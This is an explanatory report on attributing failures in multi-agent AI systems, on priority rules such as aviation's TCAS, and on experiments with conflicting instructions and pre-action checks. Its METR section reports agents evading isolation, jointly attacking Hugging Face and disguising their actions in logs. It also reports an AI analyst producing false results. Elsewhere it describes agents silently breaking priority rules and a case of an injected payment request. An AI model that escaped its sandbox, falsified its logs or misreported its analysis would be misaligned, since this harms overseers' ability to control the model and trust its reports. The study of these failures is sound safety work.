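Looking for the decisive error assumes that one mistake explains the failure, but many runs contain several. *CatchBench* (2026) describes 148 agent logs in which people marked 841 errors, almost six per log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several valid explanations, and that language models seem poor at finding them mainly because benchmarks accept only one. That is probably part of the reason, but a method that names an agent with no part in the failure is still wrong, and accepting more answers also makes a lucky guess more likely.

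Two mistakes can also combine so that correcting either one is not enough. Suppose the ordering agent had also used 20 mg per kilogram instead of 15. The order would have been 20 × 40 = 800 mg, still below the adult limit. Correcting only the weight gives 20 × 18 = 360 mg, and correcting only the rule gives 15 × 40 = 600 mg. Both doses are wrong, so neither mistake is decisive if the other agents behave as they did. Zhang and colleagues avoid this outcome by adjusting the later steps as well, which in effect repairs the ordering agent's mistake without counting it and would make the triage agent responsible.

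The experts who label the benchmarks are not always sure of their labels. In the 2025 study, they marked between 15% and 30% of them as uncertain. The TraceElephant paper reports agreement between independent labels using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.72 for the faulty agent and 0.64 for the faulty step. Both teams then settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements were. A method that disagrees with a label may sometimes have found an equally good answer.

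The most important objection for accountability is that the earliest mistake may not always deserve the most blame. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake. In their example, one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a verifier fails to notice. They hold the verifier responsible because the run could still have succeeded until then. They formally define the decisive step as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails.

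This rule gives a different answer for the wrong dose, and the answer depends on what the dispensing agent could see:

| Rule | Dispensing agent has only the adult limit | Dispensing agent can open the health record |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction brings success | Triage agent | Triage agent |
| Point after which failure is inevitable | Ordering agent | Dispensing agent |

If the dispensing agent had only the adult limit of 1,000 mg to check against, it would never have refused 600 mg, so the ordering agent had the last real chance to prevent the overdose. If the dispensing agent could have checked the child's weight in the record, it had the last chance itself. The second rule is fairer to the triage agent because it accounts for the checks the hospital had assigned to others. But it can also concentrate blame on whoever acts last. At UCSF, the overdose became inevitable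 only when the boy swallowed the tablets, so the rule would probably point to the nurse, who had less reason to distrust the order than the doctor and pharmacist who had received warnings about it.

Neither rule can select a cause that is not a step in the run, such as the choice of the adult limit or of the default unit on the UCSF screen. A log that includes each agent's settings, as TraceElephant's does, would at least show an investigator the limit, but the benchmark would still require an agent and a step number as the answer.

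### METR's reconstruction of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they had found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out in August.

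The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

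They could also trace some of the delegation. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it assigned work to often passed work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that could be traced back to that agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

To check for missing agents, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, some broke off early, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere, so the count of 700 participants is a good estimate but not complete. The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated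 them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, were also partly false because agents had disguised their actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Signing each entry would not solve this problem, because a signature protects an entry only after it is written and does not ensure that it was true to begin with.

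Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so few people could have read them in the time available. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It once overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt did not have strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change.

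METR could not test which agent's actions were decisive because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident. The investigators could not rerun it to see, for example, what would have happened if the coordinating agent had sent no assignments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

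Even with that access, a replay might not have identified one responsible agent. About 700 agents were pursuing the same goal, so the attack might have gone ahead even if any one of them had been absent. In that case, assigning each agent a numerical share of responsibility would describe their roles better than naming one agent. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour, so the investigation did not assess the decisions of the people who built and ran the test.

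## The priority rule for aircraft collision warnings

Unlike a log, which helps investigators after agents have disagreed, a priority rule settles in advance whose instruction prevails. Civil aviation has such a rule for the last seconds before a possible mid-air collision. An air traffic controller normally decides how high an aircraft flies, but an onboard computer can briefly override the controller. The international rules on which instruction to follow were unclear in July 2002, when two aircraft collided over southern Germany because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed the computer.

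### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

The computer is part of TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains it in *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011). The system works independently of ground control. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their height, and estimates how soon each aircraft will come closest:

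time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

At cruising height, pilots hear a warning of nearby traffic when this time falls to about 48 seconds. They should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction usually to climb or descend. In the 2002 accident, the advisory came when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which gives 7.11 ÷ 710 × 3,600 = 36 seconds.

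Two aircraft that both have TCAS coordinate their advice like this:

1. The first computer to identify a threat checks whether the other aircraft has already sent it a message.
2. If not, it chooses a direction from the positions and movements of the two aircraft.
3. It sends the other aircraft a restriction. If it has chosen to climb, the other may only choose a downward manoeuvre. It repeats this message every second.
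4. The second computer chooses the opposite direction and confirms it.

Occasionally, both computers identify the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice. The address is a fixed number that identifies each aircraft's transponder, written in hexadecimal (base 16). The two aircraft in the 2002 accident had the addresses 894012 and 154F38, which are 8,994,834 and 1,396,536 in ordinary numbers. If both computers had first chosen to climb, the tie would have ended like this:

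| Step | Boeing, 894012 | Tupolev, 154F38 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Climb | Climb |
| Restriction sent to the other aircraft | Downward only | Downward only |
| Result of comparing addresses | Higher, so it reverses | Lower, so it keeps its choice |
| Final advice | Descend | Climb |

In the accident, the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, which was enough for the computers to send it down and the Tupolev up. Although the address has nothing to do with which aircraft ought to climb, it works as a tie-break because either arrangement is safe as long as the directions differ, and both computers can apply the rule without negotiating.

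The FAA cites safety studies which found that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but also causes a few. Following its advice is therefore the better policy even though the advice will occasionally be wrong, because a crew with half a minute left is unlikely to recognise the exceptions.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on courses that crossed at right angles. The following account comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

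One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft from two workstations. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Because of technical work that night, the controller's radar screens no longer displayed conflict alerts and his main telephone lines were off, and the backup telephone was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus about to land at another airport.

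| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Has not yet acted | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly | Instructor orders a descent | Flies level |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the instruction | TCAS advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot complies |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Continues to descend | Descends |
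| 21:35:10 | Sees no new conflict | Continues to descend | TCAS advises a faster descent, and the pilot complies |
| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's report | Does not react to the report | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | Is dealing with the Airbus | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the descent continues | Descends |

The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

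Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have worked had TCAS not intervened, since the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller, the Boeing crew followed TCAS, and both crews were told to descend.

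The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot spoke up again when TCAS advised a faster climb, but nobody acted on his warning. Like the nurse at UCSF, he had good reason for doubt but too little standing to press it. The BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

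The controller did not know about the automatic advice. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left, and the instructor seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky.

The BFU identified two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS advice. It also identified three systemic causes: contradictory rules about TCAS, gaps in night staffing, and managers' tolerance of a single controller working alone. None of these systemic causes could be an answer in the benchmarks for finding a faulty agent.

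German law barred the BFU from assigning blame or liability, but Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, and the Swiss government accepted some accountability. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted the findings about its controller training and safety management. In *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004), the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged errors in Switzerland and announced that the Swiss president had apologised to the Russian president.

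### What the rules said in 2002

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the standards on which countries base their own aviation rules. In 2002, its documents and the manuals that airlines used gave pilots different answers:

| Document | Guidance on TCAS | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO rules of the air | Pilots must take the action that "will best avert collision", which may include following TCAS | Did not require them to follow it |
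| ICAO flight procedures | Pilots may use their "best judgement and full authority" | Left the choice open |
| ICAO technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to the advice | Appeared in a volume that mostly covers equipment |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Pilots must follow the advice even against a controller's clearance | Also called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control |
| Tupolev operations manual | Pilots must not manoeuvre against the advice | Also ranked controllers' instructions among the most important protections |

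The instructor could therefore find support in his manual for obeying the controller, although doing so broke another part of it. The Boeing's crew had clearer guidance and had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had not practised them, because the airline had no simulator with the equipment.

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities published a leaflet stating directly that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller. But the leaflet had no legal force for either airline, and the crews worked from other documents, so publishing the rule was not enough.

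### How the rule became clearer

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advice whether a controller's contrary instruction came before, during or after it. In May 2004, the BFU asked for uniform and unambiguous rules, including a ban on manoeuvring in the direction opposite to the advice. In its 2011 introduction, the FAA tells pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller, and adds that ICAO's documents contain similar guidance. *TCAS II version 7.1* lists a December 2011 regulation in which the European Union set common procedures for collision avoidance.

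The FAA's version of the rule has exceptions. A crew may decline the advice if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are certain they can keep clear of it. Warnings about the ground or dangerous changes in wind take precedence over TCAS alerts.

The rule also settles who is responsible at each moment. Once an aircraft starts following the advice, the controller no longer has to keep it at the standard distance from other traffic. That duty returns when, for example, the aircraft is back at its assigned height. A crew that ignores the advice "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". In Utah's later phases, the doctor's name on a prescription is much less informative about who is responsible.

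### When pilots still go the wrong way

Pilots do not always follow the rule, even though it is clear. The FAA describes a near-collision in Japan in 2001 in which, as at Überlingen, pilots manoeuvred against the advice. A review of other flights found that pilots occasionally went the wrong way after hearing "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which was meant to make them climb or descend more slowly. The frequency of these errors matters because TCAS can achieve adequate separation only if pilots respond in the way its software was designed for, but "occasionally" is too vague to show how much protection is lost.

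Engineers changed the system as well as the training. Version 7.1, whose technical standard dates from June 2008, replaced the confusing phrase with "level off, level off". It also changed when TCAS may reverse its advice. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could do so only if all these conditions held:

- The new direction would leave more distance between the aircraft than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
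- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advice.
- At least four seconds remained before the estimated collision.

These limits prevented frequent reversals, which might have made pilots distrust the system. But at Überlingen both aircraft were descending at almost the same height, so the conditions for a reversal never arose. Version 7.1 can detect this kind of vertical chase and reverse the advice. In a similar case, it could tell the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending.

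The designers therefore stopped relying on both crews to obey and gave the system a way to protect a crew that obeyed when the other did not. The FAA still expected aircraft with the older versions 6.04a and 7.0 to keep flying for the foreseeable future.

### Conditions for a workable rule

The accident suggests four conditions for a priority rule to work. The table applies them to Überlingen and to a version of the invented hospital chain in which the dispensing agent refuses the 600 mg order and the ordering agent resends it.

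| Condition | Überlingen in 2002 | Invented hospital chain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the rule | The Tupolev's manual was contradictory | The hospital has not set one |
| The rule is the same for everyone | The two airlines had different guidance | Agents from different firms could follow different rules |
| The overriding system has a narrow task and better information for it | TCAS met this condition | The dispensing agent has a narrow task but less information |
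| The overridden party learns of the override | The controller missed the report | Software could notify the ordering agent and a clinician at once |

TCAS deserves priority because its task is narrow and it has better information for that task than the people involved. It does not choose a route or decide who lands first, and pilots return to the controller's instructions once the danger has passed. At night and at high altitude, pilots can hardly judge another aircraft's height by eye. The controller's radar picture at Überlingen refreshed every 12 seconds, while TCAS works in a one-second cycle, according to FAA slides from 2024.

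The dispensing agent has no comparable advantage, because the hospital agents all depend on the same "weight 40", whereas each aircraft obtains the other's height directly. Letting the dispensing agent's refusal always prevail would make the child safer only if the agent had a reason to refuse, such as a weight from the health record.

Notification would be the easiest condition for a hospital to meet. The Boeing's pilots had to wait for a free radio frequency and reported their descent 23 seconds after the advice. TCAS equipment already included a link that could send such reports to controllers automatically, but nobody had activated it, and the BFU urged ICAO to develop automatic reporting. A hospital's agents already exchange messages, so sending an automatic notice of a refusal would take little extra work. The notice should reach a clinician as well as the ordering agent, which might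 otherwise keep resending the order.

### No single safe direction in a hospital

The greatest difference is that a hospital often has no response as safe as moving two aircraft apart. If TCAS raises a false alarm, a typical response takes the aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned height, and it can then return. If a dispensing agent wrongly refuses a medicine, the patient goes without treatment. Waiting an hour for paracetamol is probably harmless for a child with a mild fever, but for a patient who urgently needs insulin or an antibiotic for a severe infection, the same delay could be more dangerous than a moderately wrong dose.

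An arbitrary tie-break would not work either, because the child needs the correct dose, while two aircraft only need to move in different directions. If the ordering agent keeps its order at 600 mg and another agent calculates 270 mg, choosing the agent with the lower serial number would end the dispute but might select the overdose.

A hospital usually has more time than a flight crew. Pilots must respond within about five seconds and cannot stop to consult the controller, but a refused order can often wait while a pharmacist checks the weight. A sensible rule would therefore put a refused order on hold and name the person who must resolve it. For paracetamol, the hold could last until that person answers. For an urgent medicine, the hospital would need to set a time limit and then send the case to a second clinician, since neither releasing nor withholding the dose is safe by default. Agents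 built on language models might also ignore the rule, as some pilots did, so the cabinet should stay locked during the hold.

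## Experiments on language-model agents with conflicting instructions and pre-action checks

A hospital could give its agents a priority rule as clear as the one pilots now have, but the rule would help only if the agents followed it. Experiments from 2026 measured how often language models obey such rules and how many errors a check before each action prevents.

### The instruction hierarchy

A language model receives its input as one text, which chat software divides into messages with different roles. A system message contains standing instructions from whoever deployed the model, a user message contains a request, and a tool message contains data from other software. Any of these messages can include instructions that conflict with those in another.

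The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of these roles that developers train models to follow. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024, with system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. Security was a major motivation. In the earlier example of a payment request hidden in an email, the request would reach the agent as tool output, which should not override the user's instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that OpenAI's published rules for its models use five levels of authority, while most tests of the hierarchy use only two or three.

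A dispensing agent might need more than this hierarchy provides. It could receive instructions from the pharmacy's policy, a clinician, the ordering agent and the triage agent, and the software might give all messages from other agents the same role. The hierarchy would then not rank the ordering agent's instructions against the triage agent's, because it does not rank messages that share a role.

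### A test with up to twelve ranks

Zhang, Li and colleagues, who work at Johns Hopkins University, proposed attaching a rank to each instruction instead of each role. A tag around the instruction gives its number, and a sentence at the top of the prompt explains that the lower number wins. They built ManyIH-Bench to find out whether models can follow this system. It has 853 tasks:

- In 427 coding tasks, the model writes a short Python program while following style instructions, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces. Each task has 12 such instructions with up to 12 ranks, and on average six of them should prevail.
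- In 426 tasks based on 46 real agents, the model follows a longer and more varied set of instructions with up to seven ranks.

A model passes a task only if it obeys every instruction that should prevail. In the coding tasks, the program must also work. The ranks are random, so a model cannot succeed by favoring whichever instruction sounds more important.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate of the 13 models, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5, an earlier model, on tests with two ranks. Companies have released stronger models since the benchmark appeared in April 2026, so the best score may be higher now.

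The models are probably better at settling a single conflict than these scores suggest. A model that got each of six prevailing instructions right 87% of the time, independently, would get all six right in only 0.87⁶ = 43% of tasks. But a separate experiment suggests that the ranks themselves cause difficulty. The researchers kept the number of prevailing instructions constant and raised the number of ranks from six, with no conflicts, to twelve, with up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

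More reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks when it answered without reasoning first and 60.9% at high effort. How the prompt expresses the ranks also matters, although it shouldn't. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores, where the higher score wins, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about eight percentage points on the coding tasks. Shifting the scores by up to three without changing their order reversed the result on 8–17% of tasks for five of the six models tested. Some of those results might have reversed even with an identical prompt, since a model's answers vary between runs. Even so, a language model cannot be trusted to compare scores such as 82 and 61 correctly every time, as the collision-avoidance computers on two aircraft can do with their addresses.

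### Position, role and label

It is hard to tell why a model ignores a system message, because the message normally comes first, has the system role and is worded like a policy, and any of these could affect the result. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors by keeping the words of each instruction the same and changing how it reached the model. Their benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 scenarios with up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. They ran it on 14 open-weight models and scored almost 1.9 million replies with ordinary code.

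The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

| Arrangement | How often the instruction that came first won |
|---|---|
| Two instructions in one message | 72–95% |
| The same two in separate messages | 23–63% |
| Operator's policy in the system message, then a conflicting message: Qwen 3 models | 6–17% |
| The same test: Qwen 3.5 models | 12–42% |
| The same test: gpt-oss models | 63% and 76% |

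The operator is whoever deploys the agent, such as a hospital. Under the hierarchy, a model should follow the operator's policy when a later message conflicts with it, but every Qwen model failed to do so in most cases. The gpt-oss models did better, probably in part because OpenAI trained them to follow the hierarchy, although they also use a different chat format.

The system role did not protect the policy either. In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, it followed the policy less often when the policy was in the system message than when the same words came first in a user message with a label. The difference appeared in every model and ranged from 6 to 49 points. The role may not be the cause, because chat software also puts tool descriptions in the system message, next to the policy.

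In a hospital's chain of agents, the order of messages may depend on which agent finishes first, so the same two instructions could lead to a release on Monday and a hold on Tuesday.

Laddha and colleagues also tagged instructions with ranks, as ManyIH-Bench does. When Qwen3.5-27B reasoned first, it followed the ranks in 98.5% of the replies that acted on one of the instructions. Its score was 87.1% when replies that acted on neither counted as failures. By that stricter measure, no model reliably followed the order of even two ranks 95% of the time. These models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most of the instructions were single lines written by AI agents, so the rates might differ in a real hospital system.

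### "Release" from one agent and "hold" from another

Suppose the ordering agent tells the dispensing agent to release 600 mg, and a checking agent tells it to hold the order until someone confirms the child's weight. Both messages arrive in the same role. Unless the hospital has added a rule, the dispensing agent has to choose which instruction to follow.

Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested a similar choice, but the conflicting instructions came from two files rather than two agents. One file was a memory of the user's preferences, and the other was a procedure written by a developer. In 13 of the 52 scenarios, the memory forbade an action that the procedure required, such as migrating a database without approval. Each model ran each scenario three times under each of three conditions. The table shows how often each model took the forbidden action.

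| Model | No rule, memory nearer the task | No rule, procedure nearer the task | Rule that the procedure prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28% | 23% | 90% |

Without a rule, two models usually acted and one usually did not, so a hospital that changed the model in its dispensing agent could reverse the agent's behaviour without changing any instruction. Each figure comes from only 39 runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 90% is too large for that.

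That contrast also shows how a harmless-looking rule can remove a safeguard. Pandey's rule gave the procedure precedence in any conflict and did not mention safety or permissions. A hospital might write "follow the ordering agent if agents disagree" to end disputes about label formatting, and the dispensing agent could then apply the same rule to a hold.

The opposite rule, that a hold always prevails, would be safer for this child, but the experiments suggest that agents would sometimes break it without telling anyone. In 98.8% of the runs in which a model settled the conflict by calling a tool, it wrote no text. GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask for confirmation in 31 of its 79 written replies without a rule, but in only 11 of 53 with the rule. Laddha and colleagues searched replies for phrases that point out a conflict or hedge about it, and found them in at most 2.9% of cases. A log might therefore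 contain both messages and the release, without any sign that the agent had noticed the contradiction.

Pandey wrote all the scenarios alone and used models much weaker than the current best, so the exact percentages are a poor forecast for a new hospital system. But they still show that a developer has to test a priority rule with the model that will follow it.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

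A rule in a prompt is more text for the model to weigh. A rule in ordinary code can prevent the action whatever the model writes. Suppose the hospital lets the dispensing agent open the cabinet only by calling this function:

```python
def release(order):
    if holds.is_active(order.id):
        return refuse("This order is on hold.")
    if order.weight_unit not in ("kg", "lb"):
        return refuse("The weight has no unit.")
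    cabinet.open(order.drug, order.dose_mg)
```

The function gives the same answer regardless of the order of the messages or how forcefully an agent worded them. It would also have stopped the invented overdose, because "weight 40" has no unit. Limits built into tokens work similarly when the cabinet's software checks them.

The protection also requires that the agent have no other way to open the cabinet and be unable to cancel a hold itself. If it can do either, whether the cabinet stays closed depends on the prompt again.

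Code can also catch only the errors its programmers anticipated. If the triage agent had guessed the missing unit and written "40 kg", the order would have passed both checks. Detecting that 40 kg is implausible for this child requires her age and some medical knowledge. The hospital could add a rule for that, but not for every possible mistake. Developers therefore often combine fixed rules with a model's judgement.

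### Four stages of arbitration in a smart home

Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, describe such a combination for a house run by ten AI agents. Seven look after separate concerns, such as safety, energy, climate and privacy. When two agents send different commands to the same device, the system tries up to four methods in order:

1. **Safety override.** If one command comes from the safety agent, it wins.
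2. **Model judgement.** Otherwise, a language model chooses, using both commands, the sensor readings, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities.
3. **Past performance.** If the model fails to give a decision, a formula scores each agent's record.
4. **Fixed priority.** As a last resort, the agent with the higher preset priority wins.

The formula in the third stage is:

score = 0.6 × acceptance rate × (1 − 0.5 × conflict rate) + 0.4 × priority

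The acceptance rate is the share of an agent's past decisions that the system accepted, and the conflict rate is the share that conflicted with another agent's decisions. In this example, the energy agent decides to turn the heating off and the climate agent decides to turn it on. Their priorities come from the design, but the rates here are invented.

| | Energy agent | Climate agent |
|---|---|---|
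| Priority | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Conflict rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.24 = **0.67** | 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.20 = **0.74** |

The climate agent wins in the third stage, but the energy agent would win in the fourth. Someone who wants to know why the heating came on therefore has to know which stage the conflict was resolved in. The system logs that stage for every conflict, along with the commands and the reason.

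Rangila and colleagues say that the architecture enforces the safety override. The software identifies the safety agent by name, so that agent would still take precedence if residents raised the security agent's priority to 1.0, equal to its own. Simple rules in the devices also respond to smoke and gas before any AI agent does. However, only prompts tell the other agents to keep to their own jobs. Every agent has permission to control every device, so a climate agent could mistakenly send a command to the front door.

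A hospital could use the first stage by treating an active hold as the override. The formula in the third stage would be a poor choice for medicines. A hold always contradicts a release, so a checking agent that worked correctly would have a high conflict rate, which would lower its score. The ordering agent would keep a high score because most of its orders go through without objection. If the model in the second stage can't decide, it would be better to ask a pharmacist than to use the formula.

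The override has its own weakness, because the safety agent's command takes priority even when that agent is wrong. In a house, this may cause an unnecessary alarm, but wrongly withholding insulin could injure a patient.

Rangila and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 16 devices and injected faults such as a gas leak and a power surge. They report that arbitration resolved every conflict and always preserved the safety agent's decision, and that the system accepted all 3,916 agent decisions across ten sessions. But an accepted decision had only passed the system's validation and could still have been a bad one. They do not report how many conflicts each stage settled or how often the right agent won, so their results show more clearly that the four-stage design is possible than that it works well.

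### Three levels of safeguard in radiology

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, measured separately what fixed rules and a checking model add. Working mainly at the Charité hospital in Berlin, they built a simulated radiology department with invented patients and ran the main experiment from 4 to 10 October 2026. Six agents, each built on a different model, did three kinds of paperwork:

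- summarising a finding and whether anyone had told the referring doctor
- preparing the radiology part of a draft for a tumour board, where specialists discuss a patient's cancer treatment
- updating the status of a recommended follow-up

There were 48 basic scenarios, 16 for each task. In 43 of them, the researchers also made a version with a misleading statement in an outside document. One transfer letter, for example, gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung. The statements were mistakes that a real colleague might make and contained no instructions to the agent. This gave 91 versions, which each agent completed under three levels of safeguard, for a total of 1,638 runs:

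| Level | What happened before the agent could write to the record |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | Software checked basic matters, such as whether the agent had access and whether all the data concerned one patient |
| With fixed rules | Eleven further rules checked, for example, that a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination |
| With rules and a checker | A language model, Gemma-4-31B, also compared the proposed entry with the sources |

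If a safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice. Three radiologists had agreed beforehand on the correct handling of each case and the severity of its typical error. A high-severity error was one that could immediately affect care, such as recording the wrong side or ruling out a finding that was present. A program without a language model did the scoring.

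The table shows the share of runs with at least one high-severity error. The last column covers runs with both safeguards.

| Model | Permissions only | With rules | With rules and checker | Unnecessary blocks, out of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 63 of 78 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 14 of 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 14.6% | 67 of 113 |
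| MiniMax M3 | 20.8% | 15.6% | 11.5% | 96 of 139 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.9% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 71 of 102 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.9% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 93 of 138 |
| **All six** | **19.4%** | **16.7%** | **13.2%** | **404 of 595** |

Together, the safeguards removed about a third of the high-severity errors, a reduction of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The rules alone reduced errors by 2.8 points, but that interval included zero. The intervals for individual agents all included zero too, so the total is more reliable than any row above it, although the researchers treated the combined analysis as exploratory.

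The choice of model mattered more than the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made fewer high-severity errors with permissions alone than any other model made with both safeguards. However, a Claude model had helped draft the scenarios, and Eminovic and colleagues could not rule out that this gave Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

Misleading statements raised the error rate at every level. With both safeguards, agents made a high-severity error in 17.4% of the misleading versions and 8.3% of the others. The agents had usually read the false statement and believed it. They opened the altered document in 83% of runs whether or not an error followed, and more than half of the erroneous statements cited it as their source.

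The rules were a weak defence against that because they could check whether a letter existed and belonged to the right patient, but not whether it named the wrong lung. The barcode scanner at UCSF had the same limitation, since it could only check the tablets against an order that was itself wrong.

### Unnecessary blocks and errors that survived a block

About two-thirds of the blocks stopped a correct entry. Under the rules alone, 125 of 196 blocks were unnecessary, and half of those came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a status that had no defined check. Adding the checker raised the number of unnecessary blocks to 404 out of 595.

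These blocks did not noticeably reduce the share of tasks that agents completed correctly, which was 60.1% with permissions only and 64.9% with both safeguards. The agents could revise an entry within seconds and, unlike the doctors at UCSF, they don't tire of warnings. But in one case, the safeguards blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times without good reason. The agent asked for clarification and finished without a high-severity error, but it never saved the summary.

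The blocks would be a greater burden if a person had to review each one. The 546 runs with both safeguards produced 404 unnecessary blocks, or about 740 per 1,000 runs, while the safeguards prevented a high-severity error in about 62 of every 1,000 runs. A reviewer would look at roughly 12 false alarms for each run in which the safeguards prevented such an error. That could be worthwhile when the error is a missed lung clot, but it would also risk alert fatigue.

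Agents did not always correct an entry after a safeguard rightly blocked it. Of the runs with both safeguards, 170 had at least one justified block, and 41 of those (24%) still ended with a high-severity error. Sometimes the agent deleted only the claim the safeguard had flagged and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

Other revisions worked. In one scenario, a scan showed an unexpected clot in the lung that nobody had told the referring doctor about. GLM-5.3 recorded this correctly but added a finding from the previous day's X-ray, with a note that someone had communicated that finding. A reader might have concluded that the doctor already knew about the clot. A fixed rule blocked the entry because the X-ray finding came from another examination. The agent then removed the X-ray finding and asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot.

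In the invented overdose, if the cabinet rejected the order with the message "the weight has no unit", the ordering agent might add "kg" and send the same 600 mg again. This would be less likely if the cabinet required a new weight from the health record. More than half of the high-severity errors in the radiology study arose when the agent reported the task as complete, so the hospital should also check the agent's claim that it has resolved a problem.

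### Why checkers can share an agent's errors

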